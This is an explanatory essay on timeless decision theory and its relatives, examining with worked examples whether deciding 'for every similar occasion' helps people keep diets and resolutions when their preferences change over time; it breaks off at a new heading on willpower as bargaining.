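# Timeless decision theory and agents that change over time

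## Timeless decision theory, and four ways an agent can change

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one such theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. An agent that follows TDT chooses as though it were determining the output of the computation it runs, wherever and whenever that computation runs.

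Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory for puzzles in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice. Some readers also used it to keep to diets and exercise plans, reasoning that whoever decides whether to eat cake tomorrow will be running the same computation as whoever decides tonight. Critics answered that people change over time. They tire, learn things, lapse and come to want something else. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what exactly the theory requires to stay the same, and answering that requires knowing how the theory works.

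### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle at the centre of the subject, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor, a being with an excellent record of predictions, put the million in box B only if it foresaw that the player would take box B alone, and it has left by the time the player chooses.

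Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The player's choice cannot change what is already in box B. Let p be the probability that box B contains the million. Taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p in expectation. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

If the Predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of player, those who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Those who take both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. Causal theorists know these figures. According to Yudkowsky, they reply that the Predictor pays people for being irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people for believing that the sky is green. He thinks the point of choosing is to end up with the money.

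Evidential decision theory, the older rival of CDT, also favours the single box. It recommends the act that an agent would be most glad to learn they had performed. Yudkowsky rejects this rule too, and gives a counterexample. In a blind trial, each subject drinks one of two sodas. One soda produces an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it will get $1,000,000. The other produces a craving for vanilla and earns nothing. The subject then picks an ice cream, and eating vanilla pays $1,000. Of past subjects who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and likewise with vanilla. An evidential theorist therefore values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, and eats chocolate. But the choice of ice cream can't affect which soda the subject has already drunk, so vanilla is the sensible choice. TDT and CDT agree about cases of this structure. A timeless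 agent therefore acts on a correlation between its act and something good only if the connection runs through its own decision-making.

### The procedure

TDT builds on causal graphs, diagrams in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Yudkowsky adds nodes that stand for the results of computations, and he argues for them with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both machines down to the transistors but has not done the sum. She has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks each is equally likely. If the two screens were independent given what she knows about the machines, she would have to assign a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168. She should instead put that chance near zero,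 because both machines are doing the same multiplication. No signal passes between them, and their shared physical history can't explain the remaining correlation, because she already knows the state of both machines. So the graph needs one more node, for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen.

An agent's decision gets the same treatment. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Draw the graph of the situation as a well-informed outsider would draw it, with the agent in it.
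2. Add a node for the output of the agent's decision computation, with arrows to every place where that computation runs and to any prediction of it.
3. Set the node to one of the available acts and work out how probable each outcome then is. Do the same for every other act.
4. Weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up, and perform the act with the highest total.

The agent chooses the act a that maximises Σ u(o) · P(o | the computation returns a), where the sum runs over outcomes o and u(o) is the utility of o. A causal decision theorist computes a similar sum, but uses the probability of o under an intervention that sets the physical act to a and leaves everything causally upstream of the act unchanged.

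Yudkowsky applies this to Newcomb's problem by imagining Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. The Predictor copies Andy just after 7 a.m., runs the copy through the game, and fills box B according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The node for Andy's computation has arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's. If the node is set to "box B only", the copy takes one box, the Predictor puts the million in box B, and Andy collects it. If it is set to "both", Andy gets $1,000. A causal theorist varies what Andy does at 8 while holding the copy's choice fixed, which means imagining that the same computation gives two different answers.

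When the Predictor is fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it, a method he admits is somewhat ad hoc. With a probability of 99%, the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Taking one box remains better at any accuracy above 50.05%. Yudkowsky postponed the full formal statement of the theory because he wanted to add further conditions, so the theory exists only as the core of a procedure and a set of worked cases.

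Yudkowsky's main argument for timeless decision theory is about consistency. A causal theorist who watches a thousand games will predict the contents of box B from what each player does. When his own turn comes, he ignores that connection and treats himself as the one player whose choice has no causes. The causal theorist can reply that if some outside force, unknown to the Predictor, pressed the "box B only" button for a player who was going to take both, the box would be empty. He thinks this is the right way to imagine choosing otherwise. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment settles this directly, since the theories disagree about acts that nobody performed.

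### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one of two relatives of TDT that recur in the debate. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent may be in. Wei Dai gave the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT and TDT agents act differently in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. In Dai's version of the puzzle the agent starts with $100, so with a perfect predictor the policy of paying is worth $5,050 on average and the policy of refusing is worth $100. An updateless agent therefore pays, even after seeing heads. A timeless agent that has seen heads updates on that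 fact, concludes that paying would now only lose it money, and refuses.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. According to *Timeless Decision Theory*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, FDT keeps TDT's way of reasoning about computations but leaves open whether the agent should update. The page describes updating as TDT's basic mistake. This feature matters for someone trying to keep a resolution, because a timeless agent reasons from her present situation, in which she already sees the cake.

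### A later self as another instance

The graph doesn't require the instances of a computation to be simultaneous. Two calculators that do the same sum on different days will agree as surely as the ones in Mongolia and on Neptune. A person who weighs the same considerations on two successive evenings seems much like those two calculators.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton discusses a smoker who wants to give up soon more than he wants any particular cigarette. Each time he is about to light one, he reflects that a single cigarette gives great pleasure and does little harm, and that he can smoke it and still give up soon. Because he reasons this way every time, he never gives up. Holton points out that the desire to quit gives the smoker a reason to refuse the next cigarette only if he believes both that he will give up for good if he resists it and that he never will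 if he doesn't. Those beliefs are hard to defend on ordinary evidence, because many people give up only after several attempts, and refusing the first cigarette may be the easy part.

TDT seems to offer a shorter way to both beliefs. If the smoker's computation returns "smoke" tonight, it returns "smoke" every evening it runs, and the same goes for "refuse". He is therefore comparing a life of smoking with a life without it, and smoking just this one cigarette is not an option.

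Yudkowsky's paper encourages this idea. He takes up the philosopher Edward McClennen's contrast between Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to change his mind, and a resolute agent, who sticks to the plan and needs no ropes. Yudkowsky adds that it is better still to decide by a method that gives the same answer whenever one applies it, which makes resoluteness unnecessary. But he also gives the reply a causal decision theorist would make. Ulysses has himself tied up because he fears that his preferences will reverse, while the player in Newcomb's problem prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the Predictor moves. Success at Newcomb's problem is therefore poor evidence that the same reasoning would keep Ulysses to his plan.

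The result therefore depends on how alike the two evenings must be. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, whose output varies with its input. "Multiply 678 by 987" is a computation, which has only one output. TDT is about computations, but Yudkowsky relaxes the requirement for differences that should not matter. If Andy sits in a green room and his copy in a blue one, both will probably reach the same decision, because nobody with good reasons for a choice would base it on the color of the room. If Andy is so unstable that a few neurons could change his choice, the Predictor might find 70% of his copies choosing one way and 30% the other.

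### Akrasia and weakness of will

Philosophers distinguish two failures that resolutions are supposed to prevent, though the older literature treats them as the same. Akrasia is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand contrary desires one expects to have later, and he reserves "weakness of will" for unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires.

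He distinguishes the two with the example of two meat-eaters who both accept that they ought to give up meat. One has vowed to stop many times but succumbs whenever a rare steak appears. The other cheerfully admits the inconsistency and has never intended to stop. Both are akratic, but only the first is weak-willed. Revising a resolution is also weak-willed only if the revision is unreasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and finds after one day that the thirst is far worse than she imagined, shows no weakness in drinking. Holding out would be merely stubborn. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, later ran experiments on how people use the phrase and concluded that the everyday notion is a looser cluster that neither definition captures. The distinction is therefore shaky as an account of ordinary English,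 but it is the right one here because a person who reopens a decision and a person who fails to act on one have gone wrong at different points in the procedure.

### What can change

First, an agent's inputs can change. By next month the dieter may have learned that her diet does not work, or she may be hungrier, in a worse mood or physically weaker. Running the same algorithm on different inputs is a different computation unless the difference is irrelevant to her decision, as the colour of a wall would be, and hunger is not obviously irrelevant. In *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, Chris Leong (2018) raises the related worry that even a predictor who knew an agent's source code perfectly would be unlikely to know its exact observations, because of random noise.

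An agent's preferences can change while her information stays the same. This happens to Ulysses when he hears the Sirens, and to everyone on a smaller scale, since rewards tend to seem more valuable as they get closer. McClennen wrote of a "political economy of past and future selves", in which the earlier self acts first and the later self has its own aims. In the formula above, the two selves use different values for u(o), and it is unclear whether they still run the same computation. Yudkowsky says that Mary, who asks what is best for Mary, and Norman, who asks what is best for Norman, are in a sense computing the same thing, because "I" can replace both names. But Mary and Norman want the same sort of thing and reach the same answer, unlike Ulysses before and after he comes within earshot of the Sirens.

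An agent can also change the procedure by which she turns beliefs and preferences into a choice. People do this when they start following a rule instead of weighing each case, or when they stop following one. Yudkowsky argues that a causal or evidential agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. Whether such a change would last is a separate question, and even for idealised agents the answer has to be proved. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT.

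A decision may also never become an act. A cosmic ray can strike a calculator and make its screen show the wrong product. In the graph, what each screen shows depends on both the state of its calculator and the correct answer, though Yudkowsky mostly works with instances that function reliably. The human version is akrasia, as when someone concludes that she should go to the gym but stays on the sofa.

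That same evening on the sofa can fit several of these descriptions. She may have taken her tiredness into account and decided, on balance, to stay in. She may want rest more than she did at breakfast. Or she may have decided to go but not got up. These cases look the same from outside, but only in the last did her decision to go remain unchanged.

The general objection to TDT as a guide for such a person is that her decision now may not settle what she does later. Suppose a dieter refuses dessert from Monday to Wednesday and eats it on Thursday. One computation cannot return both "refuse" and "eat". Thursday's choice may have come from a different computation, in which case settling the output on Monday did not settle Thursday's choice. Or the same computation returned "refuse" again and something intervened between the decision and the act, in which case settling the output did not settle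 what she did. Either way, Monday's decision had less influence than she thought. To know how much less, she would have to know how likely she was to change, and in which of these ways, and a theory about the output of one fixed computation has no obvious place for that.

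## A diet kept by deciding once for every similar occasion

Zvi Mowshowitz used to stop at a pizza restaurant on his way home from class to buy garlic knots. He liked them but hated being fat. On one of these walks, he reflected that he would weigh less if he didn't keep buying the knots, and wondered whether they were worth it. He asked himself whether he would choose never to have eaten any if he could enjoy the full effect that same day. He didn't know how large the effect would be, but he easily decided that he would. He walked past the restaurant and never went in for a snack again.

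Mowshowitz told this story on LessWrong in 2011, after losing 100 pounds. He had been reasoning this way for years before he came across TDT and recognised his own method in it. Before adopting the method, he had tried precommitment, which means removing a later option in advance or attaching a penalty to it, but it had repeatedly failed him. With the new method, he expected to choose next time as he was choosing now, so he could weigh a rule's benefits against its drawbacks as if both fell today. He also no longer had to stop and bind himself in advance whenever he wanted to override an impulse, because he habitually asked which rule would be best to follow.

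He extended the method to everything he ate. For each meal he decided how much was worth eating and forbade himself to eat more. He went from three meals a day to two and gave up snacks, which cut his consumption by more than a third. He also weighed himself daily against a baseline. If he was below it, he lowered the baseline and let himself cheat a little. If he was too far above it, he cut out any meal with more calories than his average. Exercise made no measurable difference to his weight, so he put it off until the diet was over.

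Mowshowitz admits that diets like his almost never work, and he lists five things he thinks helped him. He had extraordinarily strong willpower in such matters, he already liked setting rules and keeping them, and he fully believed in what he was doing. His circumstances let him put up with hunger for a while. From the beginning, he also thought of every change as permanent.

### The inference

His reasoning outside the restaurant goes roughly like this.

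1. I will be in this situation again, with the same considerations on each side.
2. Whatever I decide now, I will decide then.
3. So I am choosing between buying the knots every time and never buying them.
4. Never buying them is better.
5. So I should not buy them now.

The second step resembles TDT. People had objected to using the theory in daily life because it seems to need another agent who reasons the same way, and such agents are hard to find. Mowshowitz replied that one's own later self can be that agent.

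But step 2 was false of his past. He had bought the knots on earlier walks, and if the same computation had run again that day, he would have bought them again. He refused because he asked a question he hadn't asked before. The diet therefore began with a change in his procedure and lasted because the new procedure stayed in place. Timeless reasoning can at most connect that first refusal with later walks on which he asked the same question or remembered his answer, not with the earlier walks. Taken literally, his question was about a life in which he had never eaten the knots. He could no longer have that life, because he had already eaten them and a timeless agent takes into account what it already knows.

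Mowshowitz's rule about the baseline doesn't quite fit step 2 either, because it gave different answers on different days. Whether he could have a large lunch depended on a pound or two. He kept the rule that led from his weight to his lunch constant, and in Yudkowsky's terms that rule is an algorithm. He was choosing a policy, which makes his method a little closer to updateless decision theory than to the theory he named.

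### The workout on 11 October

Ian Pollock's *Why New Year's Resolutions Have No Teeth* (2012) applies the same idea to a failed resolution. In his example, it is 11 October and you had planned to exercise tonight, but it is already eight o'clock, you are tired and hungry, and a quiz show is on. You tell yourself you can go for an extra-long run tomorrow, and you open a bag of Doritos. Much the same happens most nights until 1 January, when you renew the resolution.

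Looking back over the year, you have clearly made some mistake, but Pollock finds it difficult to say when. Each night you preferred the television, and you really could have caught up later. According to Pollock, nothing is wrong with the choice under causal decision theory, which compares the utility of exercising today with the utility of slacking off today, and slacking off has much higher utility. The comparison gives the same result every night, so you go a year without exercise.

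Pollock thinks Yudkowsky and Gary Drescher, who arrived at similar ideas in his book *Good and Real*, offer a better theory. He summarises both as an instruction to act as if you were deciding the output of similar decisions by similar people in similar circumstances. This might also explain why it is rational to vote and wrong to drop a napkin in the park. He acknowledges that "act as if" is contentious, because it is unclear why anyone should act as if something untrue were true. He suspects there is a good answer for the voter and the litterer but doesn't have one. But he says the person on the sofa doesn't need to pretend, because she really is deciding for her later selves.

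He gives two reasons. The first is that skipping a workout contributes to a general disposition not to exercise, just as being rude to one shop assistant makes you a little more likely to be rude to the next. The second, which he calls more controversial, is that by skipping this workout you implicitly adopt a policy of skipping whenever you feel no more inclined to exercise than you do now.

The first reason is that tonight's choice changes the person who will choose tomorrow. A causal decision theorist should count that effect along with the pleasure of the quiz show. Pollock leaves it out of his comparison, so he is too quick to conclude that there is no mistake by CDT's standards.

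The second reason is closer to TDT, and it is less strict than it sounds. Pollock's goal was about 250 workouts a year. If he has one chance to exercise each evening, he can miss 115 and still reach it. Suppose he follows the policy exactly, skipping a workout whenever he is at least as disinclined as he was on 11 October and never otherwise. He then misses his goal only if more than about three evenings in ten are that bad. If only one in twenty is, he misses about 18 workouts a year and can watch the quiz show without guilt. So whether he made a mistake depends on how unusual the evening was, and someone looking for an excuse will be inclined to think it was very unusual.

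It is also doubtful that skipping one workout amounts to adopting a policy. The person on the sofa has made up her mind about tonight. She may have no view about next Thursday, or she may sincerely intend to run then. Pollock can reply that her intentions for Thursday matter less than what she actually does in such situations, and that tonight is a sample of that. Tonight's choice is a reasonable basis for predicting what she will do on Thursday, but whether making that choice also gives her control over Thursday is a separate question.

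### Why sign a contract?

After making this case, Pollock advises readers not to rely on it. He recommends that anyone with a countable goal sign up with Beeminder, which sells commitment contracts. He had used it with limited success over the medium term. Users name a goal, set a pace and pledge money ($30 in Pollock's case). For 250 workouts a year, the pace is about five a week. Users who fall behind at any time lose the pledge, so they cannot idle until November and then try to catch up. They can change the pace whenever they like, but the change takes effect only after a week.

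Beeminder explains the delay by the "akrasia horizon", which is how far ahead people must decide to keep temptation from distorting their choice. It puts the horizon at one week, partly because of a study of online grocery orders in which people bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables for delivery the next day than for delivery the next week. A contract therefore has to bind for only a week. In 1955 Robert Strotz suggested that people use so few commitment devices because they are unsure what they will want later and what opportunities they will have. A one-week delay still leaves them mostly free to change their plans. Beeminder argues that committing before you have to is normally irrational, but makes sense for someone who will otherwise give in to temptation.

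Pollock worried about the user who signs a contract and then genuinely reconsiders whether the goal is worthwhile. A man from Beeminder replied in the comments that she can end the contract with a week's notice, so the most she can lose is the pledge or one week of unwanted effort, whichever is smaller. The notice period is a rough, automatic way to apply Holton's distinction between reasonably revising a resolution and giving in. A user who has learned that running damages her knees will still want to stop in a week, but one who wants to stop because she is tired tonight generally won't bother to change next week's target, since she expects to have more energy by then.

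An agent who had mastered timeless decision theory (TDT) would seem not to need a contract or any other way of binding herself in advance, just as a Ulysses who had mastered it would not need ropes to resist the Sirens. At eight o'clock, she would see that she was choosing between a year of exercise and a year without it, so she would exercise. Pollock agrees with the theory but still recommends binding oneself in advance.

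He isn't necessarily being inconsistent. The $30 matters at eight o'clock whether or not tonight resembles other nights, and it matters even to someone too tired to think about her computation. Pollock says that with a pledge at stake, the nightly struggle stops and the decision becomes simple. A timeless agent who expects to reason well on most evenings, but not all, might buy the contract as insurance, which costs her nothing if she never falls behind. But in buying it she accepts that deciding now doesn't settle what she does later, because the insurance would be worthless to her if she were certain that it did.

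### Does the theory make the difference?

Several readers of Mowshowitz's post accepted the diet but doubted the explanation. The commenter cousin_it thought that Mowshowitz had just needed something to convince himself and, with some ingenuity, could have used quantum mechanics or evolutionary biology instead. Somebody replied that TDT, unlike those, is at least supposed to be a method of choosing how to act. That is correct, but it shows only that TDT is the right kind of theory to justify a diet. The comment by cousin_it was about what had motivated this one, and bad arguments can motivate people too.

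Another commenter, pjeby, thought the diet almost certainly worked because Mowshowitz had imagined the alternative vividly, and that TDT had nothing to do with it. Self-help books often tell readers to compare a habit with its long-term result. Mowshowitz had instead moved the comparison into the past and asked what he would be like today if he had never bought the knots. People tend to imagine the future vaguely, and a vague benefit is less tempting than a warm snack. A different present is easier to imagine. This would explain why the question worked so well on him even though it makes little sense as a description of his options. The explanation could be tested on people who don't believe that their choices are linked, since the same trick should work for them too.

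Vladimir Nesov argued more simply that someone who buys garlic knots every day can notice that he is following a strategy of eating too much, and compare it with other strategies, without using TDT. That is surely enough to show him that the strategy is bad. But Holton's smoker also knows that his strategy is bad, and he lacks a reason to think that refusing a cigarette tonight will bring about a better one.

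Readers also disagreed about whether CDT implies the same advice for Mowshowitz. The answer depends on how much tonight's choice affects later ones, and a small effect can be enough. Suppose that outside the restaurant he values the knots at 5 and the harm from one portion at 3, so refusing leaves him worse off by 2. From a distance the knots look less attractive, and he values each later refusal at 1. An agent following CDT will then refuse tonight if doing so causes more than two additional refusals later. Over 200 walks home, this means raising his chance of refusing each time by just over one percentage point.

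Let k be the net loss from refusing tonight, v the present value of one later refusal, and C the number of later refusals that tonight's refusal causes. CDT favours refusing if C × v is greater than k. A timeless agent uses a larger number, T, which also counts later refusals that tonight's refusal doesn't cause but that are linked to it through the shared computation. The two theories therefore disagree only when k lies between C × v and T × v. For someone with a memory and habits, C is unlikely to be close to zero, so with a year of walks ahead, the causal theorist will often refuse too.

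*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes one way the causal link could work. In its model, people don't know how strong their will is, and afterwards they can't remember exactly how tempted they were, so they judge their strength by what they did. Someone who remembers giving in loses confidence and may not try next time. In simplified notation, a weak-willed person resists now if k is no greater than δ × λ × L, where L is how much the lost confidence would harm her later, λ is the chance that she will remember the lapse, and δ discounts the future. If she is certain to forget, λ is zero and she gives in. The link that TDT adds doesn't depend on memory, so it would still hold if she forgot. An ordinary dieter remembers what she ate yesterday, so it is hard to tell from her behaviour which link influenced her.

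Some of the correlation between tonight and later evenings shouldn't count under either theory. Mowshowitz says he has extraordinary willpower. If so, it helps explain both his first refusal and his later ones, and someone with less willpower could not acquire it by deciding to refuse once. Yudkowsky's soda example has the same structure, so T should include only the later refusals that depend on the decision itself.

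The commenter David Allen had a routine for dealing with the pile of doughnuts in his office cafeteria every morning. Before deciding whether to eat one, he assumed that he would make the same choice whenever the situation came up, which he found a very good approximation to how he behaved. He then worked out the consequences and treated them as immediate. Eating one 180-calorie doughnut on each of 250 working days, at 3,500 calories to the pound, would add about 13 pounds a year and cost him about $190. LauraABJ doubted that eating one doughnut predicts eating all the rest. If she is right about a particular morning, eating the doughnut would add only a twentieth of a pound, and Allen has refused it because of a calculation that doesn't apply.

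Someone else pointed out that people often refuse junk food because they have been eating it all week, in which case today's choice makes the opposite choice more likely tomorrow. The person who got the most out of the method in that discussion used it for flossing, and thought it worked well there because the situation is almost identical every night. Dieting situations vary more because they include parties and bad days. Wei Dai raised a deeper problem, that a person may want different things when a snack is near than when it is distant, and so may not be the same agent at both times.

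### How often resolutions succeed

Mowshowitz's result looks impressive beside the usual record for New Year's resolutions. In the 1980s, Norcross and Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made resolutions and found that 77% had kept them after a week, 40% after six months, and 19% after two years. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) reviews those figures and reports a higher rate among 1,066 people recruited in Sweden at the end of 2016. A year later, 54.7% of those who answered considered themselves successful.

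That last figure is probably too high for people in general. Participants had signed up for a study of resolutions, and most of them received advice and monthly reminders. Only 68.7% answered at the end of the year, and if everyone who didn't answer had failed, the success rate would be about 38%. Oscarsson and colleagues also counted people as successful if they rated their own adherence at 70% or more, and didn't check those ratings. Resolutions to do something succeeded more often than resolutions to avoid something (58.9% against 47.1%), and most of Mowshowitz's rules were about avoiding something. But he could weigh himself, which makes his success easier to believe than a self-rating.

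More recent evidence is more limited. In a survey of more than 2,000 American adults, covered in The Independent's *Eight out of 10 Americans fail on their financial New Year's resolutions*, 19% of those with financial goals for 2025 kept to them all year, but the survey came from a firm that sells debt consolidation. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025), which included a year-long American study, found that people were more likely to keep a resolution if they valued the activity for its own sake than as a means to something else. Mowshowitz doesn't seem to have enjoyed skipping dinner, but he did like keeping rules, which may have helped him in the same way.

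One success shows that a person can reason like this and keep the weight off. It doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, since the same man also had the five advantages and weighed himself every day. Someone who tried timeless reasoning and failed also had less reason to write a post about it, although one of Mowshowitz's readers did mention that he had thought of the same idea and that it hadn't cured his akrasia. And many people try to lose weight. In YouGov's *New Year's Resolutions* (2026), 23% of American adults reported making a resolution or setting a goal for 2026, and 30% of those had resolved to lose weight. That is about 7% of adults, or millions of attempts in one year, so there will be some spectacular successes by people who reasoned in all sorts of ways.

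A better test would give the reasoning to some people and not to others. Kirby and Guastello came close to this in 2001, in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. For each participant, they first found two sums such that he preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the immediate choice again, but told participants that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. This led 33% to switch to the larger, later sum. They told other participants the same thing, but added that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, which is very nearly what Mowshowitz told himself. Of these, 46% switched, but there were so few participants that the difference could have been due to chance.

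In a third version, participants had to choose once for the whole series, and 84% took the larger sums, so most people evidently preferred the patient series. If the second group had fully believed that they too were choosing for every occasion, about as many of them should have switched. Around half did not switch, perhaps because they knew they could take the smaller sum today and still be patient in ten days.

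## One person with different preferences at different times

Some people in Kirby and Guastello's experiment may have meant to take the smaller sum just once and be patient from then on. Wei Dai described the same wish in his comment on Mowshowitz's diet. He wrote that someone who discounts the future hyperbolically wants different things at different times, so her successive selves are essentially different agents. If two of these selves are at the pizza restaurant on different days, each would rather both refused the garlic bread than both ate it, but each would most like to eat it while the other refuses. The earlier self can't physically force the later one to do anything.

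Dai thought these selves were in something close to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that follows TDT can cooperate with a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Dai concluded that TDT was relevant to the diet after all.

### How preferences reverse

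In *Choice bundling, unpacked* (2021), Stein and Madden write the hyperbolic curve as V = A/(1 + kD), where V is a reward's value now, A is its size, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 per day, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, but delaying it from day 30 to day 31 lowers its value by only about 3%. An exponential discounter takes off the same percentage for every day of delay, so although she may be very impatient, she never changes her ranking of two rewards just because both have come closer.

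A hyperbolic discounter has different preferences at different times. Suppose she divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k is 1. She can either have a treat worth 4 tonight or refuse it and get a benefit worth 10 in two days. These numbers are only an illustration, and this discounting is far steeper than most people seem to apply to money. Tonight the treat is worth 4 to her and the benefit 10/3, or 3.33, so she eats the treat. A week earlier, the treat was worth 4/8, or 0.5, and the benefit 10/10, or 1, so she planned to refuse. She changed her mind without learning anything new.

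Someone whose choice reverses in this way may have the same preferences throughout, but judge how much she will enjoy something more accurately as it approaches. In that case she would have no reason to restrict her later choices, since she would expect her later judgement to be better. But in his *Annotated Bibliography*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes early experiments in which pigeons could peck a key whose only effect was to stop them from later choosing an immediate but inferior portion of grain. Only a minority of the birds learned to use the key, but those that did used it reliably. Improved judgement doesn't easily explain this, because a pigeon that expected to choose well later would have gained nothing from the key.

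### Three weeks of treats

Now suppose the same choice comes up once a week for three weeks. On the first evening, refusing every time is worth 3.33 + 1 + 0.59, or 4.92, and eating every time is worth 4 + 0.5 + 0.27, or 4.77. She therefore prefers to refuse every time when she considers the whole series, even though she prefers the treat when she considers tonight alone. Her preference changes because the hyperbolic curve is nearly flat at long delays. A week or more ahead, two extra days of waiting hardly matter, so the larger reward is worth more in both later weeks.

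But she has two more options, because she can choose one thing tonight and another later. The table shows what each combination is worth to her on the first evening.

| | Later selves refuse | Later selves eat |
|---|---|---|
| **She eats tonight** | 5.59 | 4.77 |
| **She refuses tonight** | 4.92 | 4.10 |

Eating tonight is worth 0.67 more to her than refusing, whatever her later selves do. But she would rather all her selves refuse than all eat, so her preferences are those of a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each self considers only her own night, they all eat, and she gets 4.77 instead of 4.92.

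This result doesn't require her to believe anything false. ArthurB, replying to Dai, made the same point about hyperbolic preferences in general. He thought that someone who has them but uses a classical decision procedure will be bad at reaching long-term goals, and that TDT is one way to avoid the problem.

### Do the selves make the same decision?

When two copies of a timeless agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each sees that its decision is also the other's. One can't betray while the other cooperates, so both cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual betrayal. Applied to the three weeks, the same reasoning would remove 5.59 and 4.10 from the table, and the first self would compare 4.92 with 4.77 and refuse.

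The selves don't need to be alike in every way for this to work. *notes on can you control the past* explains that cooperating in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma requires two instances of the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Two dieters who would doodle different pictures, and so aren't copies of the same mind, could still make the same choice about dessert.

It is less clear whether selves that want different things can still count as instances of one computation. The first self cares most about the first evening and the second self about the second, but their preferences may have the same form. Each puts a high value on whatever is available now and applies the same discount curve to what comes later. Mary and Norman, in Yudkowsky's example, were in a similar position, since each asked what was best for "me". If the selves use the same procedure, and "now"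 refers to a different evening for each, a timeless agent could reasonably expect them to agree.

In the three-week example, however, they don't agree. For the second self, who has one week left after her own, refusing both times is worth 4.33 (3.33 + 1) and eating both times is worth 4.5 (4 + 0.5). So she eats, even if she thinks she is choosing for both weeks. The third self has no later weeks to consider and also eats. Only the first self is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other two have no reason to cooperate with her. If the first self refuses because she thinks the others will follow, she ends up with 4.10, the worst result in the table.

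Making the series longer doesn't help if everyone knows when it ends. Suppose there are 52 weeks. The last two selves eat, as before. The self before them knows they will, so only tonight is at stake for her, and she eats too. The self before her can work this out, and so on back to the first week. The last evening of a diet differs from the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two timeless agents because there is no other player making the same decision.

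Most people don't know which dessert will be their last, and this restores much of the symmetry. Suppose each week has the same fixed chance of being followed by another, and otherwise the series ends. Every self then faces the same prospects. With the numbers above, always refusing beats always eating if that chance is about 70% or more. A timeless agent who can't foresee the end of her diet therefore has a better argument for keeping to it than one who has promised to diet until Easter.

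Moods cause trouble even without a known end. Even if the later selves would copy her decision on the first evening, refusing every time beats eating every time by only 0.15, so she will eat if a bad day at work makes the treat worth 4.2 to her that evening instead of 4. The selves could agree on a rule that takes mood into account, such as eating only on unusually bad days, but each self would have to judge how bad her own day was.

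A timeless agent could also treat the link as a matter of degree, as Yudkowsky does with a fallible Predictor. She gives up 0.67 by refusing tonight, and two later refusals are together worth 0.82 to her. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if her decision raises the chance of each later refusal by at least 81 percentage points, which is a demanding condition. With ten later weeks instead of two, the figure falls to 35 points. Just over one point was enough in the earlier example of 200 walks home, but there Mowshowitz valued each later refusal equally, however far off it was. A steep discounter gives less weight to later choices, so she needs a stronger link to them to give up anything tonight.

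### When later selves know what earlier ones did

Each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma normally chooses without knowing what the other has done, but a later self usually knows what the earlier self did. By the second Friday, she remembers whether she ate dessert on the first.

If she remembers refusing, then as a timeless agent she treats that refusal as a settled fact, like the result of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. She can't get last week's self to refuse by refusing now. In the three-week example, she doesn't care what last week's self did, because the benefit arrived five days ago. If last week's restraint lowered her body weight for good, she would be glad, but she would keep that advantage even if she ate tonight.

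Even if both selves run the same computation, last week's refusal does not guarantee that she will refuse tonight. The computation now has an extra input, the memory of having refused, and may return a different answer. People often reason, "I was good last week, so I can have one tonight," which she could not have done on the first evening.

The memory would not sway an updateless agent, since she chooses her policy in advance. But her preferences depend on when she chooses it. If she chooses on the first evening, the best policy, worth 5.59, is to eat that evening and refuse in the other two weeks. If she chooses a week earlier, the best policy is to refuse all three times, because from that distance refusing is worth more than eating in each of the weeks. To apply UDT here, one has to decide which self's preferences the policy should serve, and then explain why the other selves should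 follow a policy that suits them less well.

### Willpower as bargaining

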